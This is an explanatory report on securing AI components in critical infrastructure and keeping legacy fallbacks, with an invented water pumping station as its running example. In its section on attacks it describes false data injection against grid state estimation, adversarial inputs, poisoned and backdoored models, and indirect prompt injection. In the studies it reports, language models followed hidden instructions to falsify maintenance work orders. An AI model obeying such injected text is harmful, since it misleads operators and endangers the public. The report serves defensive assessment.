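# Securing AI components in critical infrastructure and keeping older systems as a fallback

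## What are AI components in critical infrastructure, and what counts as a fallback?

Critical infrastructure means the services and installations that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, hospitals and telephone networks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical. Many of these sectors depend on one another. NIST gives the example of a power company that loses the microwave link in its control network. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may go offline and a substation may lose power. The resulting imbalance on the grid can grow into a blackout that also affects water treatment plants and pipelines.

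Operators of critical infrastructure increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, to advise and sometimes to control. An AI component is a part of a larger system that uses a trained model to produce a forecast, a recommendation or a control command. The legacy system is the older equipment and procedures that can do the same job without a model. The fallback is whatever keeps the service going, perhaps at reduced quality, once the AI component is no longer available. The legacy system is sometimes the fallback, depending on details of equipment, wiring and staff that a description of the AI model will not contain.

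*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents. But its broad definition of AI also includes ladder logic, the rule notation engineers have long used to program industrial controllers. Under that definition, most fallbacks would also count as AI. Limiting the term to trained models is more useful for judging a fallback, because an engineer can read a fixed rule and work out beforehand what it will do with a given input, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

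### From the sensor to the office network

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. Loops can be stacked so that an upper loop computes the set point for a lower one. This makes AI easy to add, because a trained model can replace the upper loop while the lower one stays unchanged.

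In many installations the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs fixed, human-written rules for logic, timing, counting and feedback control. Hazardous processes may also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. According to NIST, these systems are typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. Other sites may have to rely on simpler devices.

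OT equipment also usually lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers, according to NIST. When an operator adds an AI component to a plant, the previous controller therefore often still works.

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table lists the levels and the established and potential AI uses that CISA assigns to each.

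| Level | What is there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory systems for one process | Models that find early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
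| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with its store of past measurements | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for office processes; analysis of OT and office data together |

Predictive machine learning is typical at Levels 0 to 3, and language models are typical at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

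The model also serves as a security plan. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office machine on Level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC on Level 1. A stricter device, the unidirectional gateway, lets data through in one direction only. An AI model that produces forecasts for people to read can work with outgoing data alone, but one that controls equipment from a higher level needs a path back down, which an attacker may also be able to use.

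The level a model runs on is a poor guide to its influence on the process. A model on Level 3 that writes the day's pump schedule has more influence than one inside a PLC that only raises alarms. The component's role is therefore a better starting point for choosing a fallback.

### Forecasting, advising and controlling

Prediction is the oldest of these roles. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), infrastructure companies have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, while generative AI and agents that act on a user's prompt are newer. In a survey reported in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. These figures don't show how each company uses its forecasts. The AI component has little direct power over equipment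 if a planner reads the forecast and decides what to do, but if scheduling software takes it in automatically, a bad forecast can affect pumps or generators before anyone reviews it.

GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, is a well-described example of a component that advises operators. It covers the next 24 hours and recommends ways to prevent congestion, which is the overloading of parts of the grid. It shows the operator a range of options with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. The operator still makes the decision. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis prepared with TenneT, Koster (2025) nonetheless criticised the current tools as one-directional because they involve the operator too little in developing the solution. This also matters for fallback, because an operator who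 is only given solutions may get less practice in working them out.

The Swiss grid uses AI for direct control. Swissgrid (2026), the national grid operator, describes a tool called the Optimizer that selects the control energy the grid needs and activates it automatically. Control energy is electricity that a grid operator calls up or turns down at short notice to keep production and consumption in balance. The Optimizer began as a decision-support tool, and Swissgrid put the automated version into operation between January and May 2025. Swissgrid recalls that some questioned why a machine should do this better than the people who had done it for decades.

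A second case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced on 29 October 2025 that AI agents were controlling part of the plant. The agents run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. Control passed to the agents in three phases. This is the vendor's account, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa defines such AI as able to handle situations it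 has not met before "to a certain extent".

Nobody seems to know precisely how common direct control by AI is, but the better evidence suggests that it is uncommon in electricity grids. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting, asset intelligence and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. NESO, the British system operator, looked at software that reconfigures the network to change power flows. It found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, where they support the control room, and it judged the technology to be at an early stage. Some of these tools may not contain a trained model.

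Some surveys suggest more ambitious use of AI. S&P Global reports that energy companies put more emphasis than other industries on AI uses that need little or no human intervention. In a Schneider Electric study covered by Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*, 400 participants from the energy and chemicals industries rated the autonomy of their own operations at an average of 3.52 on a five-step scale. But these are self-assessments, and a plant can score well with conventional automation and no trained model. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* cites an estimate by the equipment supplier Xylem that about 15% of large water utilities use AI, with 30% expected by 2026. The estimate covers AI of any kind and comes from a company that sells AI.

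Public bodies are still gathering facts about how critical infrastructure uses AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where and how operators use AI and how much they depend on it. RAND Europe is building a monitoring framework with the UK AI Security Institute. In the United States, according to Mondaq (2026), Arizona was the only state whose utility regulator had opened a formal examination of AI in the energy industry by August 2026. That regulator asked about forecasting, procurement and planning, but not equipment control. AI directly controls equipment every day at a few named sites, but any percentage for the whole of critical infrastructure would be a guess.

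### Stopping the AI, making equipment safe, keeping the service running

Operators need to distinguish between the different outcomes that "failsafe" can describe. CISA uses the word for mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control so that the service continues. A plant engineer may use it for a valve that closes when it loses power, which protects the plant but stops the service.

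Stopping the AI keeps its output from reaching the equipment but does not determine what the equipment does next. If a model has been sending speed commands to a motor, the motor's drive may hold the last speed it received, change to a preset speed or stop, depending on its configuration. Stopping the AI also requires a person or device to notice the problem. This is hardest during silent degradation, when a model's output gets worse but still arrives on time and in the right format.

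A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. For a train, this is usually standstill, and for a gas burner, it is a closed fuel valve. A state that is safe for the equipment may still cause problems for the system around it, and it may be safe only for a limited time. A generator that disconnects itself to avoid damage is safe, but the rest of the grid has to make up the missing power. Stopping the pumps that fill a water tank keeps it from overfilling, but customers continue to draw water, and after some hours the tank runs low.

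Keeping the service running is more demanding. NIST observes that systems whose failure would have a large impact often need redundant controls or the ability to operate in a degraded state. Degraded operation may mean fewer trains per hour, higher electricity bills or wider swings in water pressure. Someone has to decide in advance how much of this the public can tolerate, and for how long, because otherwise there is no standard for judging whether a fallback is adequate.

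An operator can achieve any one of these without the others. A relief valve may make a vessel safe while the model keeps issuing the commands that raised the pressure. Staff may cut off the model within seconds but have nothing to put in its place. At Fadhili, the existing control system supplies safety functions, which could protect the gas unit from its agents. It is unclear from the term "safety functions" whether the older control loops could also keep the unit working at an acceptable rate.

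### What can take over from the AI

The closest substitute for an AI controller is usually fixed-logic automation, meaning a PLC or an older controller that follows rules people wrote and can read. It reacts quickly, needs nobody on site and can keep the service going. Its rules are coarser than a model's output. A PLC that starts a pump at one water level and stops it at another ignores tomorrow's weather and the price of electricity, so the operator may pay more for the same water. Fixed logic also depends on accurate inputs, because a correct rule will give a wrong command if the measurement is wrong.

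Hardware protection such as pressure relief valves, rupture discs (thin plates that burst at a set pressure) and electromechanical relays responds to the physical process without software, so nobody can reprogram it over a network. Most of these devices act only at an extreme and leave the equipment in a safe state with the service interrupted, which makes them a last barrier rather than a full fallback. NIST counts regulators and governors among analogue controls, and a mechanical governor is an exception because it helps the service continue by holding an engine or turbine near a steady speed.

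Another fallback is manual operation, in which people turn valves and throw breakers by hand. They need information they can trust, so a plain pressure gauge or thermometer becomes valuable when the screens are dark or wrong. NIST adds that manual measures may take extra time, since operators may have to travel to a remote site, and that people may respond more slowly than automatic controls. Manual operation is not a fallback for processes with timing requirements that even skilled staff cannot reliably meet. It seems more feasible for balancing the Swiss grid, where people activated control energy for decades, so a method that does not need the Optimizer has existed, at least in the past.

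### An invented pumping station

In this invented example, pumps fill a tank that supplies a small town with water. The tank normally holds between 1,000 and 1,600 m³ and overflows at 2,000 m³. The pumps deliver up to 600 m³ an hour and the town always draws at least 200 m³ an hour, so the tank gains at most 400 m³ an hour.

An AI controller sets the speed of the pumps, so it is a component in direct control. The station also has an older PLC that can start and stop the pumps at fixed tank levels. Both the AI controller and the PLC read the tank level from the same sensor. A float switch, which the rising water lifts, works separately from that sensor and cuts power to the pumps when the tank holds 1,980 m³.

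The PLC is the fixed-logic fallback that could keep the station supplying the town. The float switch is hardware that protects only against overflow. It cannot refill a tank that is running empty, and it does not stop the AI, which may keep sending speed commands to pumps that have no power.

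## How do AI components in infrastructure fail or come under attack?

The AI controller at the pumping station depends on the tank-level sensor, its training data, its supplier's updates and the network between them. A fault in any of these can lead to a bad pump command, and an attacker with access to one of them can cause one deliberately. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a device responds, how quickly it does so and whether its values are within a permitted range. Many failures of AI components pass these checks because the commands still arrive on time and within range.

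### Failures without an attacker

A model applies relationships found in past data, and those relationships can change after training. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift and lists changes to a production process as one cause. Suppose a new housing estate raises a town's evening demand for water. The AI controller still follows the old pattern and pumps too little in the afternoon, so the tank runs a little lower each month as more families move in. The operator sees pump speeds much like last year's, and a low-level alarm set at 700 m³ does not sound until 30% of the usual minimum reserve has gone.

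Drift is a common cause of silent degradation. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a lender that gradually takes on a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time and every availability measure stays normal, but the scores become less accurate. Shelby writes about finance, but a pump controller can degrade in the same way. The paper proposes monitoring the distribution of inputs and the accuracy of outputs, and deciding beforehand how much error counts as failure. Accuracy is easier to measure for forecasts than for control commands. A water operator can compare a demand forecast with actual demand by the next morning, but can't observe how the tank would have behaved at a different pump speed.

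Unfamiliar conditions can cause a more sudden failure. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) lists poor extrapolation among the weaknesses of neural networks, meaning their output is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. A burst water main or a record heatwave can produce such inputs. CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in training data. A well-run plant has few near-disasters to record. A simulator like the one Yokogawa used for the Fadhili agents can add rare events, but only those its builders thought of. The operator may therefore receive a wrong command that looks normal during an emergency, with little time to question it.

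Language models can also hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers. CISA concludes that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. A check on format or response time won't catch a hallucination. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so an engineer who repeats a question after an incident may get a different answer and fail to reproduce the fault.

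AI components can fail by raising false alarms. An anomaly detector that checks a pumping station once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of them, the operator gets about 14 false alarms a day. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults. According to CISA, false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and they distract operators, who may then make mistakes. An operator who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

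Losing access to a model is usually easier to notice. Some OT devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection, so a network fault or vendor outage can disable it. A model can also be withdrawn at short notice, as two Anthropic models were in June 2026. Requests then fail and ordinary monitoring reports the failures, unless intermediate software keeps returning the last valid answer. It is harder to notice when the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged service, which Shelby counts among the causes of silent degradation.

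### False sensor data

An attacker who can change a sensor's readings doesn't need to tamper with the model. Researchers have recorded the effects of such attacks in SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), they ran the plant continuously for eleven days, operating it normally for seven and carrying out 36 attacks in the other four. Several attacks were meant to make tanks overflow or run too low, and others to break pipes or stop filtration. A falsely low tank-level reading can start a pump and increase the risk of overflow.

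Suppose the tank at the invented pumping station holds 1,500 m³ and an attacker makes the sensor report a constant 1,000 m³. The AI controller runs the pumps at full speed. The tank gains at most 400 m³ an hour, so it takes at least 72 minutes to reach 1,980 m³, where the float switch cuts the power. Until then, the screen shows a normal level that passes a range check. An operator could still notice that the reading has not changed after an hour of heavy pumping.

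False sensor data would mislead the old programmable logic controller (PLC) as well as the AI component, because both read the same sensor. But an AI component often takes more inputs than fixed logic does, including weather forecasts and prices from outside the plant, and each gives an attacker another possible way to attack.

A more careful attacker also hides the effect of the interference. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates such an attack on the process that adds fluoride to drinking water. The attacker sits between the controller and the equipment and first uses data to learn how the process responds to commands. The attacker then changes the commands to move the process to a different set point and adjusts the sensor signals so that the readings still look right.

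The researchers tested two detectors against this attack. CUSUM adds up small deviations over time, and PASAD compares recent readings with a pattern extracted from earlier normal operation. PASAD was more reliable when the sensors were noisy or the model of the process was inaccurate. CUSUM depended more on careful tuning and did worse against gradual attacks. The process model was simplified, so the ranking might differ at another plant.

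### False data in power grid state estimation

State estimation is the calculation that turns meter readings into a picture of the whole grid, including quantities such as voltage angles that the meters may not measure directly. Control-room staff use the result to work out what would happen if, for example, a generator broke down. Grid operators usually have more measurements than they need and use the surplus to catch bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can change the picture without triggering the usual error check.

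Their proof uses a simplified, linear description of the grid, the DC power flow model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H has m rows and n columns and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It gives the reading that each meter should show for any given state. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

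x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

Now an attacker adds a false vector a to the readings. The attacker chooses the error c that the estimate should contain and sets a = Hc. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, so the new residual is:

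(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

An invented example with one unknown shows why. Two equally accurate meters measure the same power flow and report 402 and 398 megawatts. The estimate is 400, and the residuals are 2 and −2. If an attacker adds 100 to one meter, the readings become 502 and 398, the estimate becomes 450, and the residuals jump to 52 and −52. If the attacker adds 100 to both, the estimate becomes 500 and the residuals stay at 2 and −2. The check tests whether the meters agree, so it misses errors that are consistent across them.

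Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard networks with 9 to 300 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect. In the 300-bus network, an attacker in most cases needed to compromise only 10 of the 1,122 meters to put a specific error into one state variable.

The attacker needs much knowledge and access, though. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of the paper, point out that the grid's configuration changes often and that normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators may notice something odd, and the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect.

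Protecting some of the meters can prevent this attack, because the false vector has to be zero at every meter the attacker cannot alter. If the protected meters are enough on their own to determine the whole state, only c = 0 in the equation leaves them all unchanged, so the attack is impossible. In the two-meter case, protecting one meter is enough.

More recent work weakens two of the obstacles. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the argument to the more accurate, nonlinear AC model. They treat the residual as the distance between a set of readings and the nearest set that physical laws allow, so false readings close to an allowed set leave a small residual. An attacker can construct such readings from past measurements and general knowledge of the AC equations, without a detailed model of the particular grid.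 They illustrate this with simulations of six networks with 14 to 200 buses.

They argue that the same limit applies to some AI-based detectors, such as autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs it, and the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Physically plausible false readings may reconstruct well, so replacing the old error check with a trained model doesn't necessarily remove the weakness.

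Sending data to an AI supplier can increase the risk of exposure. Xiao and Weng note that external analytics platforms increasingly process grid measurements, which creates opportunities for the data to leak. Staff may also give away information about the grid's layout. In *SoK*, a review of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that employees who use unapproved chatbots can expose sensitive operational data to outside companies.

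False readings can also mislead an automatic safety check. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested a check with standard bad-data detection on a simulated distribution grid. The check approved 95% of unsafe requests when the attacker controlled the data from solar installations and knew the operator's model and measurements.

### Inputs altered to mislead a model

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, often only slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* notes that energy researchers often use "adversarial attack" and "false data injection attack" interchangeably. The distinction is still useful, because the false data injection attack by Liu and colleagues creates a false picture of the grid that would mislead any reader, while an adversarial input may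 be almost true and exploit a particular model's sensitivity to small changes.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large error in a model's output. Suppose a load forecast depends on 168 hourly readings from the past week, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Random errors of one megawatt in every reading typically move the forecast by only about 1.3 megawatts, because they mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can shift every reading by one megawatt in the harmful direction and move the forecast by 16.8 megawatts. Each altered reading looks like ordinary measurement noise, so a check on individual readings will probably miss the attack.

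An attacker can use a neural network's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies this method to a controller that learns to regulate grid voltage by reinforcement learning. The attack adds a disturbance η to the observed state s, and no element of η may be larger than a limit δ, which is 0.0125 or 0.1 in the paper. One version takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. A stronger version takes several steps and brings the disturbance back within the limit after each. Engineers can train the controller on such inputs to make it more robust, which is the paper's purpose.

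Computing a gradient normally requires a copy of the model. According to Thapa and colleagues, an attacker can sometimes build a working substitute by sending many queries to the original and recording the answers. Black-box attacks don't use the model's internal details. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* cites a study in which such attacks significantly harmed load forecasts and power system operations. It cites others in which altered inputs caused large errors in solar forecasts and raised operating costs.

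Forecasts that use public data are easier to attack than a meter in a substation. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines attacks on the weather data behind a machine-learned load forecast, which the grid operator uses to plan how to reconnect customers after an outage. If the forecast is too low, the operator may reconnect more load than the damaged grid can supply. The temperature and forecast both look believable to the operator, and the grid's own meters are all correct.

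### Poisoned training data and compromised updates

An attacker can also corrupt the model before it goes into service. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) studies this for electricity load forecasts and mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US forecasting provider as one reason for concern. In its simulations, the attacker changes a random share of past load values by a fixed percentage. Raising the values makes the forecasts too high, which can be expensive, while lowering them makes the forecasts too low, which the paper simulates as an attempt to cause blackouts.

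For example, if an attacker raises 30% of the values in the training data by 20%, the average rises by 6%, and the model's forecasts rise by roughly the same amount. The attack in the paper targets a forecasting model that uses ordinary linear regression, so poisoning is not limited to neural networks.

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. If an attacker has altered the whole archive, the held-back data contain the same error and the model still scores well. Comparing forecasts with fresh meter readings should soon reveal a steady 6% error, unless the attacker has altered those readings too.

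A backdoor is harder to find because the poisoned examples teach the model to behave normally except when a particular trigger appears in the input. Thapa and colleagues point out that such a model can pass standard validation if the test data does not contain the trigger. The operator may then see months of good performance and trust the model more, but this performance is no evidence that it lacks a backdoor. AI-based intrusion and anomaly detectors can also have backdoors, and a compromised detector may ignore an attack that contains the trigger.

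A compromised update changes a model that the operator has already tested and accepted. The attacker may alter the model itself, a software library it needs or the channel that delivers new versions. The operator sees what looks like a routine update from the usual supplier. A digital signature can reveal changes made to the file on its way to the plant, but not changes made before the supplier signed it. Thapa and colleagues note that, more broadly, proof of origin and integrity does not show that a model will behave safely. They also find that tools for listing an AI system's parts are immature, so an operator may hear of a compromised library and not know that its own system uses it.

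### Instructions hidden in documents

Assistants based on language models often use retrieval, which means the software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these documents, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the user sees what looks like an ordinary answer.

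*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains why prompt injection through retrieved documents is hard to catch. A filter that inspects only the user's question will miss the harmful text, and models often treat retrieved documents as reliable. The attacker can also submit the text through a legitimate channel, such as a support ticket, and make it invisible to human reviewers. A single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

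*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested attacks that insert an instruction into a language model's input. Five models performed six tasks with industrial documents, including writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacker didn't need access to the models' internal details. In 3,000 trials, the attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time when the instruction was in the source document and 73.2% of the time when it was at the end of the prompt.

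Instructions to replace true information with false information succeeded in 97% of the maintenance trials, but instructions to leave information out succeeded in only 27%. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal use. This is a particular concern for infrastructure, because a work order with one wrong pressure value looks like any other work order.

The average is a poor guide to current systems, because three of the five models were small open ones, with attack success rates between 83.8% and 89.7%, and a fourth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The most resistant was a Claude Sonnet model, for which the paper gives two different version names. It followed 10.7% of the instructions overall but 45% of those that asked it to falsify information. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers counted successes by searching the output for telltale text. The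 results show that the attack can work on this kind of document and that choosing a better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Thapa and colleagues use a hypothetical scenario to show how such an attack could reach the grid. A transmission operator uses an outside vendor's AI assistant to help staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant retrieves information from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and the vendor's advisories. An attacker compromises one of these sources or a model update. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The human operator, who is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some information, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure.

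The action may change protection settings or the assumptions used to schedule generators, and so strain neighbouring systems. Other tools may reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. In this scenario, the attacker never connects to a breaker or a PLC. An authorised person carries out the harmful step, so the control system would log it as an authorised command.

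### One model at many operators

Many operators may depend on the same model, either directly or through different vendors' products. If that model has a flaw, or an attacker compromises it, all of them can fail together. Suppose ten water utilities each have an AI controller that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten controllers fail on a given day is one in 10²⁰. If they all use the same model and a shared flaw makes them fail on the same days, the chance is one in 100.

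In both cases, each utility averages between three and four bad days a year, so it cannot tell from its own records whether its failures coincide with those of others. Shelby makes this point about banks, which cannot see a shared dependency on their own or fix it with their own controls. A regulator or supplier that collects reports from many operators has a better chance of noticing coinciding failures.

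Shared forecasts can also cause trouble even when every component works as intended. If many utilities schedule their pumps with the same electricity price forecast, they may all start pumping in the same cheap hour and cause a jump in demand. Thapa and colleagues describe a worse sequence, in which a poisoned forecast causes generator scheduling errors, protective relays then disconnect equipment one after another, and the outage spreads to other systems. Automated decisions could make this happen faster than people can investigate.

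Nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely shared AI models are to cause failures that spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues describe the empirical evidence on such failures as sparse. Of the 226 sources they kept for their review, only 23 dealt with them, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The danger is still plausible, because the mechanism is simple and shared software poses the same danger.

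### How far simulations carry over to real plants

Most of these experiments took place in simulated grids and plants. Thapa and colleagues find that AI security researchers typically assume repeatable offline tests, available data and attackers with clearly defined limits. Real plants run continuously, offer few opportunities for testing and combine new software with old equipment. Their operators often cannot inspect the vendor's model.

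These differences can make an attack harder or easier. Simulated attackers often start with knowledge and access that a real attacker would have to obtain. Real operators may notice that a pump sounds wrong, and devices such as the float switch can stop the damage even when the software has failed. But real sensors drift and break, and network records are often out of date, so an attack may be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults.

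The choice of test cases also affects the numbers. Xia chose requests that would bring the grid close to its voltage limits, where a small false reading can change the decision, so the 95% figure would not apply to everyday requests. The SWaT recordings are more realistic because they record real water and pumps, but they cover one small plant for eleven days.

Mathematical results carry over to other systems better than success rates do. The proof by Liu and colleagues holds for a grid of any size that uses the linear model and the residual check. The figure of 10 meters out of 1,122 comes from one test network, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation with its own matrix H to find which of its meters most need protection.

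## How should a security assessment cover the whole system and not only the model?

AI suppliers usually support their claims with a score from test data. Suppose the AI controller at the invented pumping station chose an acceptable pump speed in 99.9% of the hours in a test year. The remaining 0.1% is about nine hours, and the score is the same whether those hours are scattered over the year or consecutive. If they are scattered, the tank evens out the errors and nobody notices. If they are consecutive and the pumps stand still, even a tank that holds 1,600 m³ runs dry within eight hours, because the town draws at least 200 m³ an hour.

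The score also leaves out everything around the model. A level sensor that sticks, an old PLC that nobody has switched on for years, or an operator who lives an hour away can turn a small model error into a dry tank. But a mediocre model can be safe if other equipment limits what its commands can do. Thapa and colleagues therefore judge people and technology together, by whether the service remains safe and recoverable when the AI is wrong, manipulated or out of date. Shelby similarly distinguishes trustworthiness from resilience. A company may own an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still have no way to continue its service if the supplier withdraws it.

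A system-level assessment covers the whole service, including its equipment, networks, staff, suppliers and fallback. RAND Europe finds no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects infrastructure resilience, so an operator has to combine methods that engineers and security specialists developed for other purposes. The table applies the nine steps of such an assessment to the pumping station.

| Step | At the pumping station |
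|---|---|
| Name unacceptable consequences | The town loses its water supply; the tank overflows |
| List AI components and what depends on them | One AI controller; the pumps and the town's supply depend on it |
| Record what each may read, recommend and command | It reads the tank level and commands pump speed without a person's approval |
| Trace connections and suppliers | It shares its level sensor with the old PLC; its supplier can change the model through updates |
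| Model threats | An attacker falsifies the level reading or alters an update |
| Analyse unsafe commands | Full speed when the tank is nearly full; no pumping while the tank empties |
| Test | Engineers feed false levels to the controller on a simulator, then switch off the AI at the real station and watch whether the PLC keeps the tank filled |
| Set acceptance thresholds | Staff treat the AI as failed if the tank drops below 1,000 m³ on three days in a week without a known cause |
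| Reassess | Staff repeat the affected steps after a model update, a sensor replacement or a lasting change in demand |

### Starting from consequences

*Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, recommends that operators define unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a function. An operator that buys a system before defining them will be tempted to call the system's weaknesses acceptable.

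The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory has a detailed method for this step, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) assume that the attacker is already inside the network, has all the passwords, understands the plant and can obtain any equipment needed. The team doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is. This suits AI components well, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely someone is to poison a particular model, while engineers can work out what an empty tank would do to a town.

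In the first of CCE's four phases, the team agrees on a boundary, such as any outage on the transmission system that costs more than one million dollars to repair. It lists events that would cross the boundary, removes those that nobody could cause by digital means, and scores the rest. An empty tank stays on the list even if drift is more likely to cause it than an attack, because an attacker could still cause it.

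With the example weights that specialists from the electricity sector chose, the severity score is:

Severity = 100 × (3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C) / 70

A is the area affected, D the duration, B the breadth of the attack across devices and systems, I the loss of confidence in the system's integrity, S the effect on safety, and C the cost. The team scores each factor 0, 1, 3 or 5, so the expression in brackets can reach 70. Organisations can choose other weights.

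Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to a power plant where a power interruption knocked out the control system. The pumps that lubricate a steam turbine did not start, and the damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The team gave 5 for duration and 3 each for breadth, integrity and cost. They gave 1 for area, because the utility could supply its customers by other means, and 1 for safety. The formula gives a total of 38, or a severity of 54%.

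The same weights can compare the two consequences at the pumping station. Suppose an empty tank leaves the whole town without water for two days. Reasonable values would be 5 for area, 3 for duration, 1 for breadth, 3 for integrity, 3 for safety and 1 for cost, which give a weighted total of 40 points, or 57%. An overflow doesn't interrupt the supply, so area and duration get 0. With 1 for breadth, 3 for integrity, 1 for safety and 1 for cost, the overflow scores 12 points, or 17%. The float switch is the station's only protection that works without the level sensor, and it guards against the overflow, the less severe of the two events.

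These scores are judgements expressed as numbers. A gap between 57% and 17% can guide spending, but a gap between 57% and 54% means little. Freeman and colleagues advise team members who disagree on a score to discuss and record their reasons.

In the second phase, the team maps everything the event involves and looks for connections that people trust but haven't checked. In the third, it works out the route an attacker would take and the information they would need. In the fourth, it tries to make the physical damage impossible through an engineering change, and relies on detection only where that isn't possible. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a study of how an attacker could cut the gas supply to power plants. The team narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better protection.

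### What the AI can reach

An inventory of AI components is hard to compile because, as Shelby observes, AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or a team adds it to its own workflow, without anyone entering it in the service's register of dependencies. The assessor therefore has to question vendors and staff as well as read purchasing records. Each entry should name a person responsible for the component. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that one participant at their workshop compared AI risk to a hot potato that executives toss to one another.

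Sorting the finished list by supplier also helps. Shelby describes one provider whose model runs a customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of customers' documents. The company could perhaps manage without any one of these, but if the provider failed, it would lose them all at once.

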